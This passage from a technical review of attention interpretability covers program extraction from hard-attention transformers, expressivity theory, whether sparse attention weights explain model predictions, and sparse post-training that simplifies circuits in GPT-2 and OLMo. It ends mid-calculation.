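The hard selection worked as intended here, and the mistake came from the one component that still adds up many weighted contributions. The retrained program made a similar mistake, answering 4, 1, 1. Both programs have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but did not recover either ranking algorithm, so a program can be fully visible and exactly faithful without anyone understanding it as a whole.

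### Accuracy lost as choices harden

The readable program can be much worse than the soft network it comes from. Partway through training, one addition model answered 90.50% of sums correctly in its soft form, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.16% right. Training for longer as the temperature fell narrowed the gap, but the run ended at 56.12%, more than 34 points below its peak.

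The double histogram results show how much this depends on chance. With improved training data, all five runs exceeded 99.89% accuracy while their choices were still soft. As the choices hardened, four runs lost accuracy, and the final scores ranged from 32% to 100%. Lee and colleagues explain that when a head stops blending several variables and uses only one, later parts of the model receive different information from what they learned to use.

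An explanation taken from the hard program would therefore describe a different computation from the one that gave the soft model its high score. For the same reason, anyone who rounds a trained model's attention to hard choices before explaining the model has to measure its accuracy after rounding.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026) extends this approach to ordinary numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. Hard attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small networks with two inputs do the arithmetic. A similar sampling method brings the choices closer to hard selection as the temperature falls from 10.0 to 0.1.

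The extraction tests whether each attention head always attends to the token a fixed number of positions back, or always to the largest or smallest number among recent tokens. For each small network, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the network's outputs. It then works backwards from the answer to assemble these pieces into a program. Because the formulas are fitted to the networks' outputs, the extracted program, unlike a Transformer Program, is not guaranteed to match the model exactly.

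The simplest results are easy to check. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the program simplifies to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

This gives 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Before simplification, the code contained coefficients such as −0.41 and 3.57 and used two heads to fetch the same previous bit.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Result for the extracted programs |
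|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, such as sums and simple physics | 8 | 6 fully accurate; 67% on division by 3 and 2% on a magnetic-field task |
| Non-linear rules, such as maximum and bitwise operations | 16 | 14 fully accurate; 98% on balanced brackets and 99% on binary addition |
| Continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillator | 5 | Average errors below 0.01 |

An earlier method for extracting programs from recurrent networks could not handle the continuous tasks, but it was fully accurate on 21 of the 24 tasks in the first two rows, compared with 20 for the Discrete Transformer. Zhang and colleagues could also influence which program the model learned. Models usually computed the larger of two numbers with arithmetic, but when the researchers removed the arithmetic networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead.

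These tasks mostly depend on a few recent values. The model fully solves running parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd), but probably because it only has to combine its own previous answer with one new bit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Which strings hard attention can recognise

That limit follows from theoretical work on hard attention. In this theory, a language is a set of strings, and a transformer recognises it if it can tell whether a string of any length belongs to it. Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that no transformer of fixed size whose heads each pick one token can recognise parity or correctly matched brackets.

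Hahn's proof fixes a few symbols so that the heads attend to them. For example, if a head attends to the first 1 in a string, fixing the first symbol as 1 makes the head ignore all later symbols. He showed that something similar works for every such transformer, layer by layer. On sufficiently long strings, it is possible to fix a small share of the symbols, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c doesn't grow with the string's length. For parity, flipping any of the free symbols changes the right answer, so the transformer must get some strings wrong.

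The same argument shows why these models can't compute majority, which is deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s. With 10% of the symbols fixed, the other 90% can still put either symbol in the majority, and a model that uses only c of them can't tell which one it is. A model can check whether a string is all 1s, because a single 0 anywhere makes the answer no and one head can search for it.

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) shows that these models can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) proves that the models cannot solve some problems in this class.

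*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies hard-attention heads that look only to one side of the current token and have no other information about position. It proves that transformers built from them recognize exactly the star-free languages, which can describe the order of symbols but not whether a count is a multiple of some number. For example, the strings that repeat "ab" any number of times form a star-free language, but the strings with an even number of a's do not. The proof also converts any such transformer into a program in a small language with only true-or-false variables, so here too hard attention guarantees a program, though not a short one.

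Hard attention can, for example, check whether brackets nested at most two deep are balanced. For "(()())", one head at each symbol attends to the previous symbol and another to the next, which identifies the two adjacent pairs "()". At each remaining bracket, a head then attends to the nearest other bracket outside those pairs, and the model checks that the two match. Each level of nesting needs another step like this, so a fixed number of layers can't handle unlimited depth.

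### Averaging over ties

Hard attention can compute more if a head splits its weight evenly among all tokens tied for the highest logit, instead of picking one. When every token ties, the head computes an average, which can show whether more than half the tokens in a string of 0s and 1s are 1s. Hao and colleagues show that this version can also do everything that picking one token can, because a small penalty for position breaks any tie.

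| Task | One token per head | Average over ties |
|---|---|---|
| Are all symbols 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Do brackets match, up to a fixed depth? | Yes | Yes |
| Do brackets match, at any depth? | No | Yes |
| Are there more 1s than 0s? | No | Yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | No | Yes |

The "yes" answers in the last column assume that the model can store numbers precisely enough. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) analyses models that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. Averaging over ties is then exactly as powerful as softmax, and both are weaker than picking one token. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) adds that at finite precision the comparison depends on whether a head picks the leftmost or rightmost of the tied tokens. So no type of attention is the most powerful under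 all assumptions.

### How closely softmax can imitate hard attention

Softmax needs a lower temperature to imitate a hard choice when the gap between the top logit and the rest is smaller. With a gap of 1, a head needs a temperature of about 0.09 to put 99% of its weight on one of 1,000 tokens. But hard attention can act on arbitrarily small gaps. A head that picks the most recent of several matches has to favour later positions slightly, and with bounded position information, the difference between neighbours shrinks as the text gets longer. If the gap is 1/1,000, the required temperature is about 0.00009.

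In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues work out what this means for whole transformers. An induction head that returns the latest match needs either a temperature proportional to 1/n or position information that grows with the text. Published constructions for other tasks have gaps as small as 1/n³ and need an even lower temperature. These requirements are far stricter than the ln n scaling that is enough for a fixed gap, so a theorem about hard attention may not apply to a softmax model with an ordinary temperature.

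Softmax attention can also compute things that attention to a single token cannot. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) construct a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length, without adjusting the temperature or using layer normalisation. They also prove that one layer is not enough. Changing any one of an input's n symbols changes its parity, but the average number of single-symbol changes that alter a one-layer model's answer grows only slightly faster than the square root of n.

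### What transformers learn in practice

A proof that some parameter setting works doesn't mean that training will find it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes this point about its own results, because transformers are hard to train on some tasks they can provably perform.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories with training results. They trained four-layer softmax transformers on inputs of up to 256 symbols, and separately tested whether models trained on up to 32 symbols could handle 256. The models learned majority and extended it to the longer inputs, contrary to the theories based on hard attention. The models failed on parity, even on their training examples, which suggests that training fails to find a solution the architecture can represent.

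The star-free theory still predicted 15 of 19 outcomes correctly when training and test inputs had the same length. Many of its correct predictions were that transformers would fail, as they did on 11 of the tasks. A theory in which heads can only take uniform averages predicted 16 outcomes correctly. It correctly predicts the outcome for the majority task but wrongly predicts that transformers can't learn the basic induction task. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a family of retrieval tasks, a network with uniform attention needs width that grows exponentially with the size of the task, while one with a single softmax head needs only linear growth.

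## Whether sharper weights are better explanations of a prediction

Sharper attention weights leave fewer words to inspect, but there is little evidence that those words explain a model's prediction more accurately. In text models, the weights usually apply to vectors that already combine information from many words, so a single large weight doesn't necessarily identify a single word. Sparse attention has done better in some, but not all, image tasks where researchers know which region is relevant.

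### The claim that fewer weights are easier to read

Softmax gives every word some weight, so anyone who reads the weights as an explanation has to choose a cut-off. Sparsemax removes that choice by setting some weights to exactly zero. In one of Martins and Astudillo's examples, a model compares "A young girl wearing a pink coat plays with a yellow toy golf club" with a second sentence that contradicts it, and sparsemax gives nonzero weight only to "a pink coat" and "yellow".

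Peters, Niculae and Martins (2018), in *Interpretable Structure Induction Via Sparse Attention*, defend the idea that sharper weights are better explanations by appealing to parsimony, the principle that simpler explanations are more plausible. They compare sparse attention with older statistical methods that set most of a model's coefficients to zero. Those methods select the same variables for every input, whereas sparse attention selects different words for each one.

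Their main illustration comes from a 2017 paper by Niculae and Blondel, in which a model shortens a news sentence to "russian defense minister calls for joint front against terrorism". Softmax gives every word some weight, while sparsemax reduces the weight of irrelevant words to exactly zero. A third normaliser, fusedmax, also encourages equal weights for neighbouring words, so that whole phrases stand out. This comparison relies on how the three heat maps look and doesn't test whether the highlighted words caused the output.

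### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace doubted attention as an explanation for two reasons. Very different weights could give the same prediction, as in their film review example, and attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also from 2019. They argued, as Kadem and Zheng describe it, that attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. They also objected that the other measures of importance aren't a ground truth. For example, if a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either word may leave the model's prediction unchanged, although both contributed to it.

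*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) used IMDb film reviews to repeat a central experiment from the dispute. The model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. Replacing its attention weights with very different ones, while keeping everything else fixed, reduced accuracy from 90% to 76%. Training a new model to have very different weights left accuracy at 90%.

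A trained model therefore depends on its attention weights, but an equally accurate model can have quite different ones. Meister and colleagues suggest that the second model moves information between its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each word, which would let different weights collect the same content.

### Varying sparsity with sparsegen

In the rest of their study, Meister and colleagues test whether sparsity makes attention a better guide to the words that matter. They used three binary classification tasks: sentiment in IMDb reviews, sentiment in the shorter texts of SST, and topic in 20 Newsgroups messages. They trained a BiLSTM and a small transformer with two layers of one head each. Both models classify a text from an attention-weighted average of the hidden states.

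To control the amount of sparsity, they used sparsegen, a normaliser from 2018 that extends sparsemax:

$$\text{sparsegen}(z) = \arg\min_p\ \|p - g(z)\|^2 - \lambda\|p\|^2, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

The constraints on p are the same as for sparsemax, and g is a function applied to the logits. The second term rewards concentrated weights when λ is positive. If g leaves the logits unchanged, expanding the squares gives

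$$\text{sparsegen}(z) = \text{sparsemax}\!\left(\frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

so 1 − λ acts as a temperature. For logits of 1.5, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| λ | Weights |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 |
| −1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| 0 (sparsemax) | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

Raising λ makes the weights sharper as well as sparser, so an experiment that varies only λ can't tell which of the two matters.

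Meister and colleagues measured the importance of each word in two ways. The gradient measure is the size of the output's response to a small change in the word's input vector X_i. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output when the word is missing. Both divide by the total over all words:

$$g(x_i) = \frac{\|\partial f/\partial X_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial f/\partial X_k\|}, \qquad D(x_i) = \frac{|\hat y - \hat y_{-i}|}{\sum_k |\hat y - \hat y_{-k}|}$$

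Here f is the model's output function, ŷ is its output on the full text, and ŷ₋ᵢ is its output on the text without word i.

### Why a sharp weight can point to a blend

An attention weight applies to a hidden state, which usually contains information about more than its own word. In "the film was not good", half of the content of the hidden state at "good" might come from "good" itself, 40% from "not" and the rest from the other words. A model could put all its weight on that hidden state and correctly call the review negative. The heat map would highlight only "good", which would look like a mistake even though the model also used "not". Induction heads also rely on hidden states that contain information about other words.

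Meister and colleagues measured this mixing by computing how strongly each word influences the length of a hidden state. They then took the normalised entropy of these influences, so a higher score means more mixing.

| Model | Normaliser | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
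| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 200-word text, a score of 0.72 corresponds to about 45 equally influential words, and 0.46 to about 11. Even if attention selected exactly one hidden state, it would not identify one word.

In the averages Meister and colleagues report, sparsemax models have slightly less mixing than softmax models in five of the six comparisons, and only 0.01 more in the sixth. This doesn't support their suggestion that encouraging sparsity may increase the mixing. The evidence for mixing is good, but it applies to both softmax and sparsemax models.

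### A conflict in the published results

Hidden states might mix words and still leave only a few words important to the final output. Meister and colleagues therefore computed the entropy of the gradient importance scores at many values of λ. They report that this entropy was high in all models. They also give its correlation with λ:

| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
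| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

A larger λ means sparser attention, so these negative correlations mean that entropy falls as attention gets sparser. Importance would then concentrate on fewer words, as supporters of sparse attention expect. But Meister and colleagues conclude the opposite in the text, that entropy rises with sparsity. The conflict remains in the published conference version, which has the same numbers and the same sentence.

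Either the signs in the table or the sentence must be wrong, unless the calculation used λ with its sign reversed. The two readings support opposite answers to the question in the paper's title. The correlations also compare only the order of the values. A coefficient of −0.935 means that the sparser setting had the lower entropy in about 97% of pairs (if there are no ties), but the drop could be tiny each time. Until someone recomputes the figures, this result is weak evidence for either answer.

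### Agreement between weights and importance

Meister and colleagues also tested whether the words with large attention weights were the important ones. The table shows the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradient importance, first for words and then for hidden states.

| Model | Normaliser | Words: IMDb | 20 News. | SST | Hidden states: IMDb | 20 News. | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
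| BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Sparsemax weights are an excellent guide to which hidden states matter in the BiLSTM, partly by construction, because a hidden state with zero weight adds nothing to the average and gets no gradient. The weights are a much poorer guide to which words matter.

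On IMDb, attention's correlation with word importance fell as λ rose, and Meister and colleagues take this as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful. Switching from softmax to sparsemax had a less consistent effect, lowering the correlation in seven cases and raising it in five across all models, datasets and both measures of importance. The correlation fell most clearly in the transformer under the gradient measure, but with leave-one-out importance on 20 Newsgroups it rose from 0.05 with softmax to 0.14 with sparsemax.

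Part of the decline may also come from the statistic. Kendall's τ-b, the rank correlation they used, cannot reach 1 when one list has many ties and the other has none. Sparse weights have many ties at zero, while the importance scores of words rarely tie. If s of n words have nonzero weight, all different, the highest possible value is

$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(n-s)(n-s-1)}{n(n-1)}}$$

With 10 nonzero weights among 100 words, the correlation can be at most 0.44, and with 5 it can be at most 0.31. We should therefore expect the correlation to fall as attention gets sparser, even if the model keeps selecting the most important words. A fairer test would remove the top five words under each normaliser and compare how much the output changes.

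### Guessing the output from the highlighted words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They treat an explanation as a message about a classifier's decision. An explainer picks some words from the text, and a "layperson", who sees only those words without their order, has to guess what the classifier answered. The communication success rate is the share of correct guesses:

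$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{number of texts where the layperson's answer matches the classifier's}}{\text{number of texts}}$$

The layperson was usually a simple linear model. The tasks were sentiment (SST and IMDb), news topics (AG News), ratings of Yelp reviews, and SNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, the layperson also received the whole second sentence. The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention, and replacing softmax with 1.5-entmax or sparsemax hardly changed their accuracy.

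Attention was a better source of messages than gradients. In the softmax classifier for IMDb, messages made of the ten words with the largest attention weights had a success rate of 93.1%, compared with 86.3% for the top ten words by gradient and 67.3% for ten random words. Building the message by repeatedly removing the most attended word gave 92.2%.

Success rates are harder to compare between normalisers. Treviso and Martins warn that the rates are comparable only for the same classifier, because one classifier's answers may be easier to guess than another's, whatever the explanation. The increase on SNLI from 78.7% with softmax to 82.9% with sparsemax therefore doesn't prove that the sparsemax weights explain more. Treviso and Martins also report how often the layperson gave the right answer to the task itself. The messages in this comparison contain a fixed number of words, from 4 to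 10 depending on the dataset.

| Normaliser | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.4% | 89.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 83.3% | 89.6% | 95.7% | 70.8% | 73.4% |
| Sparsemax | 81.9% | 89.6% | 94.5% | 71.0% | 74.8% |

The gain is below one percentage point except on SNLI. Sparsemax is slightly worse than softmax on two datasets.

Exact zeros can also set the length of the message. Sparsemax selected 2.6 words on average in SST, 12.9 in IMDb and 23.9 in Yelp, while 1.5-entmax selected 4.7, 28.2 and 60.6. The success rate rose with the first few words and then fell as messages got longer, because a layperson who sees every word learns nothing about which ones the classifier used.

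### Human readers

Treviso and Martins repeated the test with people on 200 texts from each of two datasets. Two annotators saw the selected words in a shuffled word cloud and guessed the label. The table lists their success rates alongside the linear model's rate on the same SNLI examples.

| Message | IMDb: words | IMDb: people | SNLI: words | SNLI: people | SNLI: linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
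| Top words, softmax | 5 | 89.3% | 4 | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Top words, 1.5-entmax | 5 | 89.3% | 4 | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Top words, sparsemax | 5 | 89.0% | 4 | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| All words with nonzero sparsemax weight | 12.8 | 87.8% | 8.0 | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Top words by gradient, softmax classifier | 5 | 73.5% | 4 | 65.8% | 72.5% |
| Explainer trained together with a linear layperson | 2.7 | 96.8% | 2.8 | 58.0% | 93.5% |

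People did equally well with softmax, entmax and sparsemax on film reviews. On SNLI, the linear model's success rose by 11.5 points from softmax to sparsemax, while people's success fell by 3.8 points. With 400 human judgements per condition, that drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the linear model's improvement carries over to people.

Softmax attention can also give a short list of words if only those with the largest weights are kept. For readers of film reviews, the top five softmax words worked as well as the average of 12.8 words that sparsemax selected on its own. Shortening the softmax list requires no retraining, but the discarded words still contribute to the model's output.

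Attention can also be judged by whether it falls where people look. Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, trained models to answer questions about images and compared their attention with a record of which blurred regions people chose to reveal. The rank correlation was 0.33 for softmax and 0.32 for sparsemax, so exact zeros alone did not make attention more like a person's. It rose to 0.37 with TVMAX, a normaliser that also favours equal weights for adjacent regions, so that a model attends to whole objects.

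### Guessing an output and identifying its causes

The two text studies measure different things, so their conclusions can both be right. Meister and colleagues asked whether attention identifies the words that affect the output when changed or removed. Treviso and Martins asked whether someone could guess the output from the highlighted words, and they describe success as a sign of how plausible the explanation is.

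A message can succeed even if its words didn't cause the prediction. An explainer with access to the classifier's answer could send "excellent" for every positive review that contains the word, whether or not the classifier used it. Treviso and Martins recognised this risk in training an explainer and a layperson together, because the pair could develop a private code. They banned very common words from the messages and, by the end of training, gave the explainer the classifier's answer only 20% of the time. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal state. The resulting messages had fewer than three words each and the highest human success rate on film reviews, but they came from a separate model rather than the classifier's own attention.

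An explanation can also be correct without helping most readers guess the prediction. For example, a classifier might label a review negative because of an unusual punctuation mark, but few readers would guess the label from that mark.

Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is nevertheless more faithful by construction, because words with zero weight are not part of the classifier's average. This holds for hidden states, but their classifiers are recurrent networks, so a word with zero weight can still affect the answer through its neighbours' hidden states. The mixing that Meister and colleagues measured therefore applies here too. The preprint by Meister and colleagues acknowledges the more favourable result in a footnote that the published version leaves out.

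### Tests where the relevant image is known

Researchers can avoid the problem of measuring importance by building a task in which only one part of the input is relevant. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, combined nine small pictures into each example. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to identify which; the other eight show something else. The training data don't indicate which picture is relevant.

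A scoring network processes each picture separately and assigns the attention weights, so no information passes between pictures before attention. A classifier then receives the weighted average, either of the raw pictures or of features from a hidden layer. The measure of interpretability is how often the relevant picture gets the highest score.

| Normaliser | Raw: accuracy | Relevant picture first | Entropy | Features: accuracy | Relevant picture first | Entropy |
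|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 1.03 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 1.13 |
| Softmax, trained with a penalty on entropy | 94.8% | 80.0% | 0.81 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 0.85 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 0.49 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 1.06 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 1.27 |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 0.07 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 0.12 |

Sparsemax found the relevant picture much more often than softmax when the model averaged raw pictures, but not when it averaged features. Sparsemax was also no better than softmax on a second, synthetic dataset (77.1% against 77.8%).

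Sharpness doesn't explain the gains. The entropy penalty made softmax sharper but didn't improve the result with raw pictures, and it worsened the result in the other setting. Spherical softmax, which divides each squared logit by the sum of the squares, was slightly more diffuse than ordinary softmax but found the relevant picture over 91% of the time in both settings. The choice of normaliser seems to affect what the scoring network learns, as well as how concentrated its weights are.

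Pandey and colleagues also show how a model can be accurate while attending to the wrong picture. Suppose the scoring network gives high scores to two of the three relevant classes but scores the third below the irrelevant pictures. The average then looks irrelevant whenever the third class is present, and the classifier can learn to answer "third class" when it does. One such model was 100% accurate but scored the relevant picture highest only about 67% of the time. Sharpening its attention after training would highlight the wrong picture more clearly in the remaining cases.

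### Entmax in a trained image model

*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* tests sparsity in a much larger model without retraining it. CLIP learns to match whole images with captions. It divides each image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. Comparing these vectors with the names of objects gives a rough map of where each object is. The paper replaces softmax with entmax at α = 1.2 in the last layer and scores the maps by the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

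The study also changed how the layer computes its logits, comparing queries with queries or values with values instead of queries with keys. These alternatives tend to group similar patches.

| CLIP model | Logits from | Softmax | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | Queries and keys | 13.4 | 23.3 |
| Smaller | Queries only | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Smaller | Values only | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | Queries and keys | 6.5 | 12.6 |
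| Larger | Queries only | 6.1 | 17.5 |
| Larger | Values only | 24.6 | 30.9 |

Entmax helped most where softmax had spread attention over patches outside the object. In the smaller model with logits from values, softmax had already concentrated attention on the right object, and entmax removed useful weight. This was the only case in which the share of attention on other patches of the same object did not rise. Increasing α further also reduced the gains, because entmax then removed relevant patches as well.

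Two controls help to explain the improvement. Both used the smaller model with standard attention at a lower image resolution, where softmax scored 13.4 and entmax scored 21.8. Removing the same number of patches at random left the score at 13.4, so it matters which patches get zero weight. Softmax at a temperature of 0.5 scored 19.4, achieving about 70% of the gain from entmax. The study tried only this temperature in the comparison, and a lower one might close the rest of the gap.

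These are the best results for sparse attention, because the outlines give an independent standard. They show that sparser weights can locate an object more accurately, but not that the weights explain a decision CLIP made, since entmax changes the computation and therefore the decision. The outlines also record only where an object is, and a model may recognise a horse partly from the field around it.

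### The gap for large language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether making a large language model's attention sparser makes the attention weights better explanations of its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of interpretability research, lists readable attention patterns as the benefit of training for sparse attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does make language models' attention sparser, but its evidence is about circuits, which the next section covers.

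Other work on language models suggests that choosing the right heads matters a great deal. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that averaging attention over all heads does not reliably identify the earlier tokens that influenced an output. They learn how much weight to give each head by training on the effects of removing tokens. The resulting scores match those from methods that need many removals for every new text, and the attention stays as diffuse as before.

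A few heads are sharp enough to be useful unmodified. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions from a supplied document. In the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, they found a low-entropy head whose attention peaks on the words that contain the answer, while other heads were diffuse or pointed to the wrong place. Their method, which uses one such head per model, identified the source of answers better than the other methods they compared.

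However, a sharp weight in these heads does not always explain the prediction. When the models ignored the document and answered from memory, the heads still attended strongly to the answer in the document. Their attention showed where an answer was available, but not which source the model had used.

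## Whether sparser attention gives simpler circuits

Retraining a language model to use very few attention edges makes its circuits smaller on the simple tasks researchers have tested, and its predictions only slightly worse. The main evidence is *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), in which Draye, Lei and colleagues removed more than 99.5% of the attention edges in two existing models. But these circuits are from the retrained models, which differ from the originals, and the remaining attention isn't necessarily sharp. Other researchers have found small circuits by making a model's weights or neurons sparse, sometimes with attention as diffuse as possible.

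### A gate on every attention edge

The method comes from *SPARTAN*, in which Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer to predict how a scene of moving objects changes, with one token per object. They wanted its attention to show which objects affect which. Two billiard balls, for example, should have an edge between them when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart. Ordinary attention doesn't guarantee this, because a model can give weight to irrelevant objects without predicting any worse. Applying a cut-off to the weights may then keep a useless edge or drop a necessary one.

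Lei and colleagues therefore put a random gate on every edge. The gate from token i to token j is open (A = 1) with a probability that depends on the query and key, and closed (A = 0) otherwise:

$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The logistic sigmoid, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The α's are ordinary softmax weights, and a token behind a closed gate adds exactly nothing to the head's output. Gumbel-softmax makes the random choice trainable.

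Adding up the gate probabilities gives the expected number of open edges, which training can then reduce. In the "green tea and green" example, the model could do this without changing the softmax weights at all. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, while the gates depend on their actual size, so lowering all four logits by 2 closes gates and leaves the weights as they were:

| | green | tea | and | green | Total |
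|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the gate is open | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| The same, with all logits 2 lower | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1.39 |

The gates add no parameters, since they use the model's existing queries and keys. Draye and colleagues could therefore continue training an existing language model instead of starting from scratch. They argue that top-k attention would be less suitable because it gives every query the same number of edges, when a head often needs none.

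### A penalty that adjusts itself

A penalty on open edges has to be the right strength. If it is too weak the model stays dense, and if it is too strong the model closes every gate and stops predicting well. Draye and colleagues avoid choosing a strength by setting a target τ for the prediction loss and minimising the number of open edges subject to that target:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)\Big]$$

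Here θ stands for the model's parameters, A_l for the gates in layer l, and λ for a multiplier that training updates along with the model. λ rises when the loss is above the target, which shifts training toward prediction, and falls when the loss is below it, which gives the penalty on edges more weight. During the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the loss jumped at around step 100,000, and the penalty weakened automatically until the model had recovered.

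SPARTAN's version of the method penalises every path from one token to another, including paths through several layers. If token 1 passes information to token 2 in one layer, and token 2 passes it to token 3 in the next, there are two edges but three paths, because token 1 now reaches token 3 as well. Draye and colleagues' version counts only the edges, so a missing edge between two tokens in one of their models doesn't show that one had no influence on the other. The information may have travelled through a third token.

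The models were also trained to keep their predictions close to those of the original models. Each run used one H100 GPU, for 7 days with GPT-2 and 14 days with OLMo.

### How many edges remain

GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its attention edges open and OLMo with 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 for the original model, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The target losses correspond to perplexities about 2% higher than the original for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its scores on a set of standard benchmarks.

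Sparser attention may have worsened GPT-2's performance more than the comparison with the original model shows. The sparse model was retrained for 1.2 million extra steps on short texts, while the original had no extra training. A dense copy with the same extra training might have reached a loss below 3.48. A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-1B included this control, training a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. The sparse version had about 0.4% of its edges open, and the two were almost equally good at finding a hidden fact in a long text (91.9% for sparse, 91.8% for dense).

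The similar percentages describe very different heads because the texts had different lengths. The table assumes each percentage is a share of the edges that causal masking allows.

| Model | Text length in training | Possible edges per head | Open edges per head | Open edges per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 2,080 | about 5 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 131,328 | about 580 | 1.1 |
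| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | about 134,000 | 16 |

An average GPT-2 head attends to nothing at 59 or more of the 64 positions, but across all 144 heads each token still receives about ten edges. An average Llama head has 16 open edges per query, a figure that could combine positions where the head selects one token with others where it averages over hundreds. Nearly all the detailed work on circuits uses GPT-2 or OLMo on short prompts, so it is unclear how readable attention would be on longer ones.

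A gated head can output exactly zero by closing all of its gates, which an ordinary softmax head can only approximate by using an attention sink. This may explain why the sink mostly disappears in the retrained GPT-2, where attention to the first token occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on.

### Closed edges still take part in softmax

The gate multiplies the softmax weights without rescaling them, and closed edges stay in the softmax denominator, so the weights on open edges no longer sum to 1. GPT-2's queries have 64 entries, so the model divides each query-key product by 8 to get the attention logit, but the gate uses the undivided product. The gate therefore opens with a probability of 99.97% when the logit is 1 and 0.03% when it is −1. For any one query, the open edges are nearly always the ones with the highest logits.

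Suppose the last of 64 tokens gives one token a logit of 1 and the other 63 a logit of −1. Only the first gate is likely to be open, but the weight behind it is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 63\,e^{-1}} = 0.105$$

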